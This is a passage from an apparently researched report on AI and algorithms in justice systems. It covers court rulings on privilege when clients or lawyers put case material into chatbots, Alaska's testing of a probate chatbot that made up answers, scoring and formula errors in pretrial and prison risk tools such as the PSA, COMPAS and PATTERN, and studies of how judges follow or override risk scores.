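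The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reveal his lawyers' strategy. The judge wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an outside expert a lawyer brings in to help, but he did not decide that point.

A paid business account with strict confidentiality terms would address only the second of the three reasons. The other two would still apply to a client who used such an account without a lawyer's instructions.

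### Where courts disagree

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on the same day, according to Proskauer, a law firm. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a company wanted to see how a self-represented plaintiff had used ChatGPT and other AI tools in the case. The judge refused because work product loses its protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, and AI programs are "tools, not persons", as quoted by the NDNY-FCBA, a federal court bar association in New York. A Colorado court agreed with this reasoning in March in *Morgan v. V2X*.

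The rulings differ partly because the plaintiff in *Warner* had no lawyer and was doing a lawyer's job, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The legal rules also differ. Sharing a secret with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection is harder to lose. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* concludes that both courts applied existing law without expanding or narrowing it.

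That reading is mostly right, but two disagreements remain. Rakoff treated Anthropic like any other third party, which is hard to reconcile with "tools, not persons". He also rejected an earlier decision from his own district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) calls the resulting uncertainty an immediate risk for companies. Until higher courts settle these points, a cautious lawyer has to plan for the stricter view.

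### When the lawyer uploads the documents

Heppner typed in the material himself. In Britain, a solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The documents included letters to clients and decision letters from the Home Office, the government department in charge of immigration.

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (also known as *Munir*), a 2026 Upper Tribunal ruling, Judge Fiona Lindsley said that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, which breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. Lawyers who do this must report themselves to their regulator and should consult the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. She said that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft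 Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

This is stricter than Rakoff's reasoning, which depended on the terms of one privacy policy. It is also technically doubtful, because ChatGPT is not open source and text typed into it does not normally appear on the public internet. An open-source model running on a law firm's own computers might send nothing outside the firm. The important question is who can see, keep or reuse the text. The product's name is not enough to answer that, because many companies sell public and business versions of the same tool with different data terms, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes.

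The tribunal was dealing with lawyers' misconduct, not with an opponent's demand to see the documents. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* calls its remarks the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI tools. A later court deciding whether an opponent may read such uploads could take a narrower view. But the solicitor's duty to report applies whether or not privilege is lost.

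Before anyone types in client material, someone at the firm should read the data terms for the exact version and account in use, checking whether the company trains on the text, how long it keeps it, and to whom it may disclose it. That check would have stopped the solicitor. Lawyers should also warn clients about chatbots at the first meeting, because no firm can control what clients type at home. If a lawyer wants a client to use a chatbot, a written instruction would at least give the client the argument that Heppner lacked.

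### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts fared better than the other organisations in this section because their staff found the errors before the public did. The courts were building the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. A user who gets a wrong answer might file the wrong form or mishandle an estate, and probably has no lawyer to notice the mistake.

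The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, paid for the initial work, and the company LawDroid built the chatbot, AVA. AVA was meant to answer only from the court's probate material, but in testing it went beyond it. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that when asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though the state has none. The team had trouble with made-up answers like this whichever model it used.

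Staff wrote 91 test questions for AVA, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles in the first round. In response, the team turned the court's material into question-and-answer pairs and vetted everything AVA could draw on. Test users also complained about AVA's condolences because they were already hearing them from everyone in their lives, so the team removed most of them.

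The AVA project was supposed to take three months and took well over fifteen. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as in the final testing phase in February 2025. The courts released it in January 2026 (Court Leader's Advantage, *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode*, 2026). Final testing therefore lasted about eleven months, and a court planning a similar project should probably expect the same.

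Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, normally accepts releasing imperfect software and improving it later, but she wanted AVA to be completely accurate because people would act on its answers. The team eventually lowered its goals. It had hoped AVA could match the court's human helpers, but Marz told NBC News that they were "not confident" a chatbot could do that yet.

The public version covers only Alaskan probate, gives no legal advice and does not accept documents. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells users to check each answer against the court web pages AVA links to. It also tells them not to enter personal information, which is sensible because the court keeps transcripts to improve the service. The links make checking easier, but the court still leaves that work to grieving people who came to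 the chatbot because they found the process confusing.

Staff found that the 91 questions took too long to mark, so they cut them to 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage. The short list includes questions that AVA had answered wrongly, some complicated ones and some basic ones that users are likely to ask. It is a good way to check whether old mistakes have returned, but weak evidence of overall accuracy. Even if the questions were a random sample of what users ask, a perfect score on 16 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence, compared with about 3% for a perfect score on 91. The developers have also had repeated chances to correct AVA's answers to the short list, so it could score better on those questions than on new ones.

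The models behind AVA will change as companies retire old ones, and each replacement could introduce new errors. Running all 91 questions would cost about 50 cents at the rate LawDroid's founder gave for one setup, so nearly all the expense is staff time. The court could reasonably compromise by running the short list after small changes and the full list, with some new questions added, whenever the model changes. Some questions should have no answer in the court's material, because AVA invented the law school when it should have replied that it had no answer.

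## How do staff mistakes distort risk scores?

A risk score can be wrong because someone filling in a form from a criminal record got a single answer wrong. This is harder for a judge to check than a doubtful brief, where the judge can open the cited cases, because the score usually arrives as a number or a recommendation.

### How a points-based score works

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help judges decide whether to release people before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the tool, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research helps courts use it. The formula is public. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points for every answer, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) adds the tables that turn points into scores.

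A staff member answers questions about nine factors:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

Software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Each result uses only some of the factors and has its own point values for them.

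Suppose police arrest a 20-year-old for shoplifting while an earlier charge against her is still pending. She has one misdemeanour conviction, for which a judge sentenced her to 20 days in jail, and she got out after 10 for good behaviour. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to count any sentence of 14 days or more, based on the length the judge imposed rather than the time served. But the staff member scoring her case sees the 10 days and answers "no" when asked whether she has a sentence that counts. The table shows the effect on her new-arrest score.

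| Question | Points available | Correct answer | Answer entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence of 14 days or more | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total points** | 13 | 8 | 6 |
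| **Score from 1 to 6** | | 5 | 4 |

Her other two results stay the same because they don't use the question about earlier sentences. Whether the lower score matters depends on what her county has decided to recommend for each score. If it recommends supervised release at 4 and no release at 5, the wrong answer changes her recommendation from no release to supervised release.

A mistake can change a risk score more when it involves more points. Most levels of the new-arrest score cover two points, so a two-point mistake always moves the score by one level, unless the lower of the correct and mistaken totals is nine or more. Missing a felony conviction lowers the total by one point and often leaves the score unchanged. For example, 5 and 6 points both give a score of 4. Missing a pending charge lowers the total by three points, which can lower the score by two levels, and it also takes a point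 off each of the other two results.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, "to avoid human error". This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but staff still have to read the record and choose the answers, which can be tricky. A 20-day sentence served over ten weekends counts, but two 10-day sentences imposed on the same day don't. Missing one hearing that covered two cases counts as two missed court dates. If a record from another state doesn't show whether a charge is still open, staff leave the charge out, so an incomplete record tends to lower the score.

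### The Lamonte Mims case

San Francisco began using the PSA in May 2016. The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a nonprofit, did the scoring for the sheriff's office. According to *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021), the county used a grid to turn the missed-court and new-arrest scores into a recommendation, which was either one of three levels of supervision or "Release Not Recommended". Some serious charges automatically led to "Release Not Recommended", and others raised the recommended supervision by one level.

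On 4 July 2017 police arrested Lamonte Mims, 19, for gun possession while he was on felony probation for breaking into cars. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that Judge Sharon Reardon followed the PSA recommendation and released him on 11 July under "assertive case management", which requires regular check-ins. Five days later, robbers took a camera from Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint and shot him dead. Prosecutors charged Mims and Fantasy Decuir, 20, and said that surveillance video showed Decuir shooting French while Mims robbed him. Both pleaded not guilty.

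Nancy Rubin, who ran the nonprofit, told reporters that someone on her staff had apparently miscalculated how many days Mims had previously spent in jail. According to *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, a *Wired* article republished by TRAILS, the district attorney's office said staff had failed to enter an earlier jail term, and that the PSA would have recommended holding Mims if they had entered it.

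KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reports that Mims had six points, which put him in an orange zone for release with conditions. A jail term in San Mateo County should have added two more and put him in the red zone, which meant no release. KTVU doesn't name the scale, but the figures fit the new-arrest points, where an earlier sentence adds two.

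The prosecutor could have noticed the omission. In the court transcript that KTVU quotes, he told the judge that the assessment appeared to take account of everything in his file. He asked only that Mims, if released, report at least four times a week at first. The judge should also have had Mims's criminal record. If a jail term was missing from the form, either it was missing from those papers too or nobody compared them with the form.

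The sheriff's office later contradicted the story of a staff error. Its spokeswoman, Eileen Hirst, told KQED that the calculation was "not incorrect" and that city officials had rerun the numbers several times to make sure (*Bail or Jail?*). KQED reports no explanation for the reversal.

Both accounts came from people with a stake in the outcome, and neither included the sentencing record that would settle the question. The two sides may have disagreed about how to read that record, which even careful people could interpret differently. Rubin had promised to retrain staff on the "various ways sentences to jail may appear on RAP sheets" (criminal records). The current manual tells staff to ignore a sentence that a judge suspended in favour of probation, and Mims was on probation. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits both statements better than a typing mistake does, and it makes the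 case weaker evidence of a data-entry error than most retellings suggest.

Even a correct red-zone score might not have kept Mims in jail, since San Francisco judges later released 27% of the people the tool recommended holding. In September 2017 the county expanded the list of charges that automatically produce "Release Not Recommended" to include possessing a firearm while barred from having one. Skog and Lacoe don't link this change to Mims, but it means that a mistake about an earlier jail term can no longer change the recommendation for anyone facing that charge.

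### How accurate was San Francisco's scoring?

In a 2017 NPR report carried by WGBH, a spokesman for the district attorney said that staff had miscalculated scores "on many occasions". The available checks neither confirm this nor rule it out.

In the first check, *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) recomputed the final recommendations for 1,916 assessments from the year before the Mims case. Their results matched the staff's in 97.4% of cases. Nearly all the mismatches came from a single square of the county's grid, where staff had to make an extra judgement. But Lum and colleagues took the missed-court and new-arrest scores as given, so they didn't test whether staff had read criminal records correctly.

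They did find a larger problem in the police charges that staff entered. In about 27% of settled cases, charges that never led to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter. A dropped charge isn't necessarily false, and the PSA has to use early charges because people would otherwise wait in jail while prosecutors reviewed their cases. Still, if a charge was inflated, the recommendation can be misleading even when staff copy the charge correctly.

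In the second check, which is more recent and much smaller, the sheriff's office reviewed 22 assessments and judged them 98% accurate, above its goal of 85%. San Francisco Superior Court objected in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) that the sample equaled 0.27% of the 8,134 assessments the nonprofit completed in 2025. The court had reason to stress the weaknesses because it wanted to move the work to the county's probation department. The nonprofit had stopped taking new clients by September 2026, according to Solinsky Duryea (2026), *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready*.

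The objection is still sound, because even if all 22 assessments had been perfect, up to 13% of the year's total could have contained a mistake, at 95% confidence.

The 98% may be the share of individual answers that were right. It can't be the share of assessments without any mistake, because one faulty form among 22 would reduce that share to 95%. If it is the share of right answers, about four of the 198 answers (nine on each form) were wrong. If mistakes occur independently at that rate, about one assessment in six contains at least one, or roughly 1,350 assessments a year. An 85% goal measured in the same way would be very lax, since about three-quarters of assessments could contain a mistake.

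### One wrong tick on a COMPAS form

Anyone with Mims's record and the published points could have recalculated his score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, had no such formula. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he had written to, told his story in the Washington Monthly in 2017.

Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and lined up a job and a place to live. The parole board denied him parole in July 2016. It listed his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, among its significant concerns.

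New York's version of COMPAS used both a prisoner's official disciplinary record and the evaluator's opinion. Question 19 was "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The staff member who filled in Rodríguez's form ticked "yes". Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so Rodríguez could show that the tick was wrong but couldn't calculate how much it changed his score.

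Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners to see how much question 19 mattered. One man's answers matched his own except on that question. Another man had been reassessed with only that answer changed from "yes" to "no", and his score had dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This is strong evidence that the question could change a score a lot, though it doesn't show exactly how much it affected Rodríguez's. If the software combined answers in complicated ways, the same answer could have mattered more for one prisoner than for another.

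In September a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the original form should not go to the board again, but nobody corrected the answer. Rodríguez went before the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time it granted parole. The score therefore didn't make release impossible, so the tick can't fully explain the first refusal, though it may have kept him in prison for about six more months.

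An operator ticked the wrong answer, but the prison's failure to correct it was arguably worse. By September the prison knew which answer was wrong, and it had at least three months to fill in a new form.

### When the formula itself is wrong

A mistake on one prisoner's form affects one person, but in 2020 two outside researchers found mistakes in a tool called PATTERN that affected thousands of federal prisoners.

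The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create the tool. It uses up to 15 items, such as age, criminal history and courses completed, to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend within three years of release. The Bureau of Prisons then rates each prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Whether a prisoner is rated low or medium affects early release. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay at low or minimum risk earn another five.

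The department hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to review PATTERN in August 2020. They found faults from three sources, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

| Source | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The department's published tables | Three sets of point values and one cut-off differed from those in the developers' analysis. In the score for violent reoffending by women, for example, criminal history carried up to 20 points when it should have carried up to 10. |
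| The developers' data | The developers counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. They also measured age and 11 other items at release, although staff have to score them earlier, at the assessment. |
| The prison bureau's scoring | The bureau ignored infractions more than 10 years old and counted those from pretrial detention. The developers' final model did the opposite on both points. |

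The bureau also scored prisoners with the misprinted values. It correctly followed the published descriptions for most of the items that the developers had miscoded. But the developers had calculated the points from different data, so a staff member could have answered every question correctly and still produced a wrong score.

If the developers' data for the prison-factory item recorded a man who worked 200 days as having completed 200 work programmes, his behaviour after release would have counted towards the points for "two or more" programmes. The bureau correctly credited the same man with one programme. The points for "one programme" and "two or more" would therefore have been based on groups of people who didn't match the descriptions on the form. In this kind of model, a fault in one item can also change the weights of the others.

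Hester and Labrecque corrected the data and reran the developers' method, which changed the weights for 37 of the 60 possible item entries. They then compared the old and new versions for everyone in custody on 28 November 2020. Of 122,891 men, 5,130 (4.2%) crossed the line between low risk and the higher levels. If the new version is correct, the old one had rated 2,793 of these men too high and 2,337 too low. Among women in custody, 348 (4.5%) crossed the line. In total, 14,170 men and women (about 11%) moved from one risk level to another.

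The scoring typos alone had put 1,745 people in the wrong category, and the bureau agreed to reassess only those people straight away. The first version of the review, released on 20 January 2021, had included a promise to reassess all 14,170. A footnote in the corrected version explains that the Attorney General had not approved the new weights.

The department said the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners out of the programmes that earn them. However, the bureau was also using PATTERN scores to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The review gives no count of people who stayed in prison, or went home, because of a wrong score.

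The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) says that the bureau corrected the typos after the first review, but the department didn't formally adopt the rebuilt version of PATTERN until April 2022. By then the tool had been in use for more than two years, and its faults had been public for 15 months.

The later review found that the rebuilt tool predicted reoffending well among people released in fiscal 2019, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.745 to 0.776. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so a coin toss would give 0.5. The reported AUCs for the faulty version were 0.77 to 0.79 on an earlier group.

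The faults had therefore not shown up in the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people overall. Thousands of people near a cut-off can change category without changing that ranking much. A court or prison that checks only a tool's predictive accuracy could easily miss faults like these.

Even with the errors fixed, the rebuilt tool still overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. The earlier versions had done the same, and the review concludes that the rebuild neither worsened nor solved the problem. Coding mistakes had not caused the overprediction, so correcting them was unlikely to remove it.

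### How closely do staff agree?

Researchers measure how common scoring mistakes are by having several people score the same person with the same tool, since individual cases can't show this. The degree to which the scores agree is called inter-rater reliability.

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed:

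ICC = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation from staff disagreement)

If true differences between people account for a variance of 9 and staff disagreement accounts for 3, the ICC is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Perfect agreement would give an ICC of 1. At an ICC of 0.63, disagreement is large. If people's true scores typically differed from the average by 10 points, staff disagreement would typically raise or lower a person's score by nearly 8.

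Staff who misread a rule in the same way will agree with each other and still be wrong, so a better test of accuracy compares their scores with experts' scores. *Does staff see what experts see?* (2017) made this comparison for 78 staff members who used the California Youth Assessment and Screening Instrument (CA-YASI) to score young people's risk factors. Their total scores had an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.63 with the experts' scores, and only 59% of the staff scored with "good" accuracy.

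Staff agreed with the experts more closely on facts than on judgements, averaging 0.72 for legal history but 0.52 for attitudes favourable to crime. Glenn Rodríguez's question 19 called for a judgement, because it asked how a prisoner appeared to the person filling in the form.

Relatively new staff agreed with the experts more than long-serving staff did. Long-serving staff may drift away from the manual as they come to trust their own impressions. New staff may also have had more recent or different training. Either way, supervisors shouldn't assume that experienced colleagues' scores need less checking.

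Labrecque, one of the two PATTERN reviewers, had earlier tested trained raters on the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a tool for classifying and managing offenders. *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (Labrecque, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) found adequate to strong agreement between raters across the tool's sections, but accuracy varied widely between items and sections. An acceptable figure for a whole form can therefore hide questions that staff often get wrong.

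Studies evaluating risk tools rarely examine whether staff agree with each other's scores. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites a review in which fewer than 4% of studies had done so. It also describes the most useful study of the harm such disagreement causes, by Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque.

Duwe and Rocque studied a tool that Minnesota's prison staff scored by hand. Agreement among the staff was high, with ICCs from 0.81 to 0.94, but a fully automated version still predicted reoffending better. Duwe and Rocque then divided the men's assessments into five groups to see how prediction changed as agreement fell. Where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, which researchers usually call "good", the AUC was 0.05 lower for manual scoring than for automated scoring.

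About 8,000 people leave Minnesota's prisons each year. Duwe and Rocque estimated that manual scoring with "good" agreement between staff would misclassify over 1,000 more of them than automated scoring would, or about one in eight. Misclassified people are those rated high-risk who didn't reoffend and those rated low-risk who did. Minnesota's staff agreed more closely than that, so the estimate is more relevant to places whose staff score like those in the CA-YASI study.

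Duwe and Rocque concluded that the usual labels are too generous and proposed stricter ones. The table applies both sets of labels to the results above and to another result cited in the brief, for an older tool in the same family as the LS/CMI.

| What researchers measured | ICC | Usual label | Stricter label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-YASI, attitudes favourable to crime | 0.52 | Adequate | Poor |
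| CA-YASI, total score | 0.63 | Good | Poor |
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised | 0.65 | Good | Poor |
| CA-YASI, legal history | 0.72 | Good | Poor |
| Minnesota's tool | 0.81 to 0.94 | Excellent | Adequate to good |

The stricter labels make sense for decisions about someone's liberty because they reflect what happened to predictions in Minnesota. But they rest largely on one state's data, and a tool with different questions could lose more or less accuracy at the same level of agreement.

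### Should software fill in the answers?

Duwe and Rocque argue that agencies should invest in automation instead of putting ever more effort into manual scoring. In a fully automated system, software takes the answers directly from official databases. The PSA's rule forbids calculating scores by hand, but a person may still look up and enter each answer. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that people sometimes wrongly call such tools automated.

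Full automation saves time and removes disagreement between staff, since the same record always produces the same score. Duwe and Rocque estimated that Minnesota would get back nearly $22 for every dollar it spent on automation, or $2.8 million in total within five years. That implies a cost of roughly $130,000, which seems cheap if automation would also prevent many wrong classifications.

Automation works best for questions with factual answers. No database could have answered question 19 for Glenn Rodríguez, because it asked for an opinion. Duwe and Rocque suggest replacing such questions with recorded facts, for example by checking whether a prisoner has had any visitors instead of asking whether he is a "social isolate". COMPAS already used Rodríguez's disciplinary record, so New York could perhaps have dropped question 19.

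The main objection to automated scoring is that one coding error affects every case where the misread rule matters. Suppose a programmer misreads the PSA manual and makes the software count days served instead of days sentenced. The software would give the wrong answer for everyone whose good behaviour turned a 20-day sentence into 10 days in jail, including the shoplifter in the earlier example. An inter-rater reliability check would miss the error because the software would give the same wrong answer each time. A staff member who misreads the same rule affects fewer people, and a colleague who reads it correctly might notice the difference.

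PATTERN shows that the objection is realistic. Duwe, a leading advocate of automation, was one of its three developers, and the tool still had serious coding faults. The developers had worked under a tight legal deadline, which a government shutdown made tighter. Scoring software also can't check whether a database is right, so it would have copied the unproven police charges in San Francisco just as the staff did.

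A fault in a formula is easier to repair, once someone finds it, than thousands of separate staff mistakes. Hester and Labrecque found the fault in PATTERN's formula within months because they could read the developers' code and data, and software could then rescore everyone in custody. Correcting the staff mistakes would require someone to reopen each person's record.

Automation therefore seems better for factual questions, provided that outsiders can inspect and test the code before anyone's release depends on it. Other agencies could copy the test used in the PATTERN review. The consultants and the bureau's researchers separately calculated scores for all 130,669 people in custody, and compared the two versions of the tool only after confirming that their results matched. If the developers and the bureau had run the same test in 2019, using the bureau's scoring sheets and the developers'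 original data, they would probably have found many of the mismatches before scoring any prisoners with the tool.

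## Do judges rely too much on AI advice, or too little?

A correctly calculated risk score helps only if the judge uses it well. Judges can follow bad advice, perhaps because of automation bias, or override good advice, perhaps because they distrust the tool or overrate their own judgement. Legal writers have worried more about automation bias, but in field studies judges often override risk scores, and many of those judges would make better decisions if they followed the scores.

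### Why one case can't settle the question

If a judge follows a tool's advice to release a man and he commits a burglary a month later, the advice may still have been right. If 20 of every 100 people with his score commit a new crime, detaining all of them would also lock up 80 people who would not have committed one.

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody knows what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't solve it just by looking at released defendants with the same risk score, because the judge may have detained him for a reason the score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give the example of a gang tattoo in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts.

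Judges also have aims besides preventing new crimes. A sentence usually has to reflect the seriousness of the offence, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk person for a grave crime may have assessed the risk correctly. Bail is easier to study because in some places judges may consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Even there, two judges can agree about the risk but disagree about how many people it is acceptable to detain to prevent one crime.

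Researchers therefore need many cases, preferably ones in which chance determines whether the judge sees the advice.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised field trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random half of these cases, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. The judge then chose between cash bail, which a defendant must pay to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

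The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could also see how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge had not seen it. The percentages in the table come from their case counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
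| Judge chose a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own counts, however, 70% is how often the judge agreed with the tool without seeing its advice. Seeing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18.

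Randomisation also makes it possible to compare mistakes despite the selective labels problem. As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 people in each half. With the advice, 680 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and without it, 700 do. Because the split was random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge must therefore have imposed cash bail on about 20 more of those people when the advice was available. This comparison gives the difference in such mistakes between the halves, but not the total number.

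Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following all of the tool's recommendations would probably have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. The judge was therefore probably right to reject many of the tool's recommendations. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts, though newer models might do better.

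These are interim results from one county, covering around 40% of the cases in the trial. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Opposite changes like these can offset each other, leaving a small average effect.

The trial's design may also have weakened the effect of the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a model in which judges respond more to recommendations when they see them more often. The Dane County judge saw them in half the cases, so the effect might be larger in a court that shows them in every case. The judge could also have learned what the tool usually recommends and applied that knowledge in the other half, which would have made the two halves more alike.

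### When do overrides help?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in an American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, so the better judges probably didn't just have easier cases.

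According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group had only about six people. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. Judges can therefore improve on an algorithm by using facts it lacks, but only if those facts are relevant.

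The results from Angelova and colleagues and from Dane County are compatible because the tools and judges were different. Telling judges to follow the tool more often would probably have reduced mistakes in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied and increased them in Dane County. A court can't tell whether its judges override its tool too often until it has measured the tool's accuracy.

Overriding a more accurate tool would do more harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could cut crime, which they measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. But the researchers assumed that the algorithm made the decisions, and real judges would override some of them.

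In Virginia, judges often overrode a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher.

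Age, marriage and employment were linked to sentences more lenient than the tool's advice, while black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Judges may have a legitimate reason to be lenient towards someone with a job, such as keeping that person employed, but the racial difference is much harder to justify. The tool's influence also faded over time, so judges did not seem to be growing dependent on it.

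Advice can have a much stronger effect when it protects a judge from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. In close cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes, because they could point to it if a released person went on to commit a crime.

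Elections can also make judges follow a tool's harsher advice more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova and colleagues (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon after, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. A court that tracked only how often judges followed the tool might count this as a success.

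### How strong is the case against over-reliance?

Studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a tool suggest larger effects than the Dane County trial did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 observational studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If half of defendants went to jail before a court adopted the tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that about 39% did afterward.

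However, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. For example, if a county changes its bail rules when it introduces a tool, a before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute the effects of both changes to the tool. The Dane County trial avoids this problem, so its small effect deserves more weight even though it comes from one county.

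Laboratory studies have found that judges are susceptible to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Thomson Reuters describes a study in which anchoring and other biases influenced decisions by 167 federal magistrate judges, and a later one in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. A risk score could have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test whether judges defer to a tool.

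In experiments, people have often relied too little on an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, advice made participants more accurate, but on average they still did worse than the algorithm. Participants in a laboratory don't risk jailing the wrong person, so judges may react differently.

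Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. This seems right about judges' average response to risk scores, though Albright's results show that the response can be large in close cases. But the evidence doesn't show that judges notice when a particular score is wrong. A judge might override the tool often and still accept a score that a clerk calculated from someone else's record. Testing this would require showing judges some scores that the researchers knew were wrong, which none of these field studies did.

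### Do the findings apply to AI drafts and summaries?

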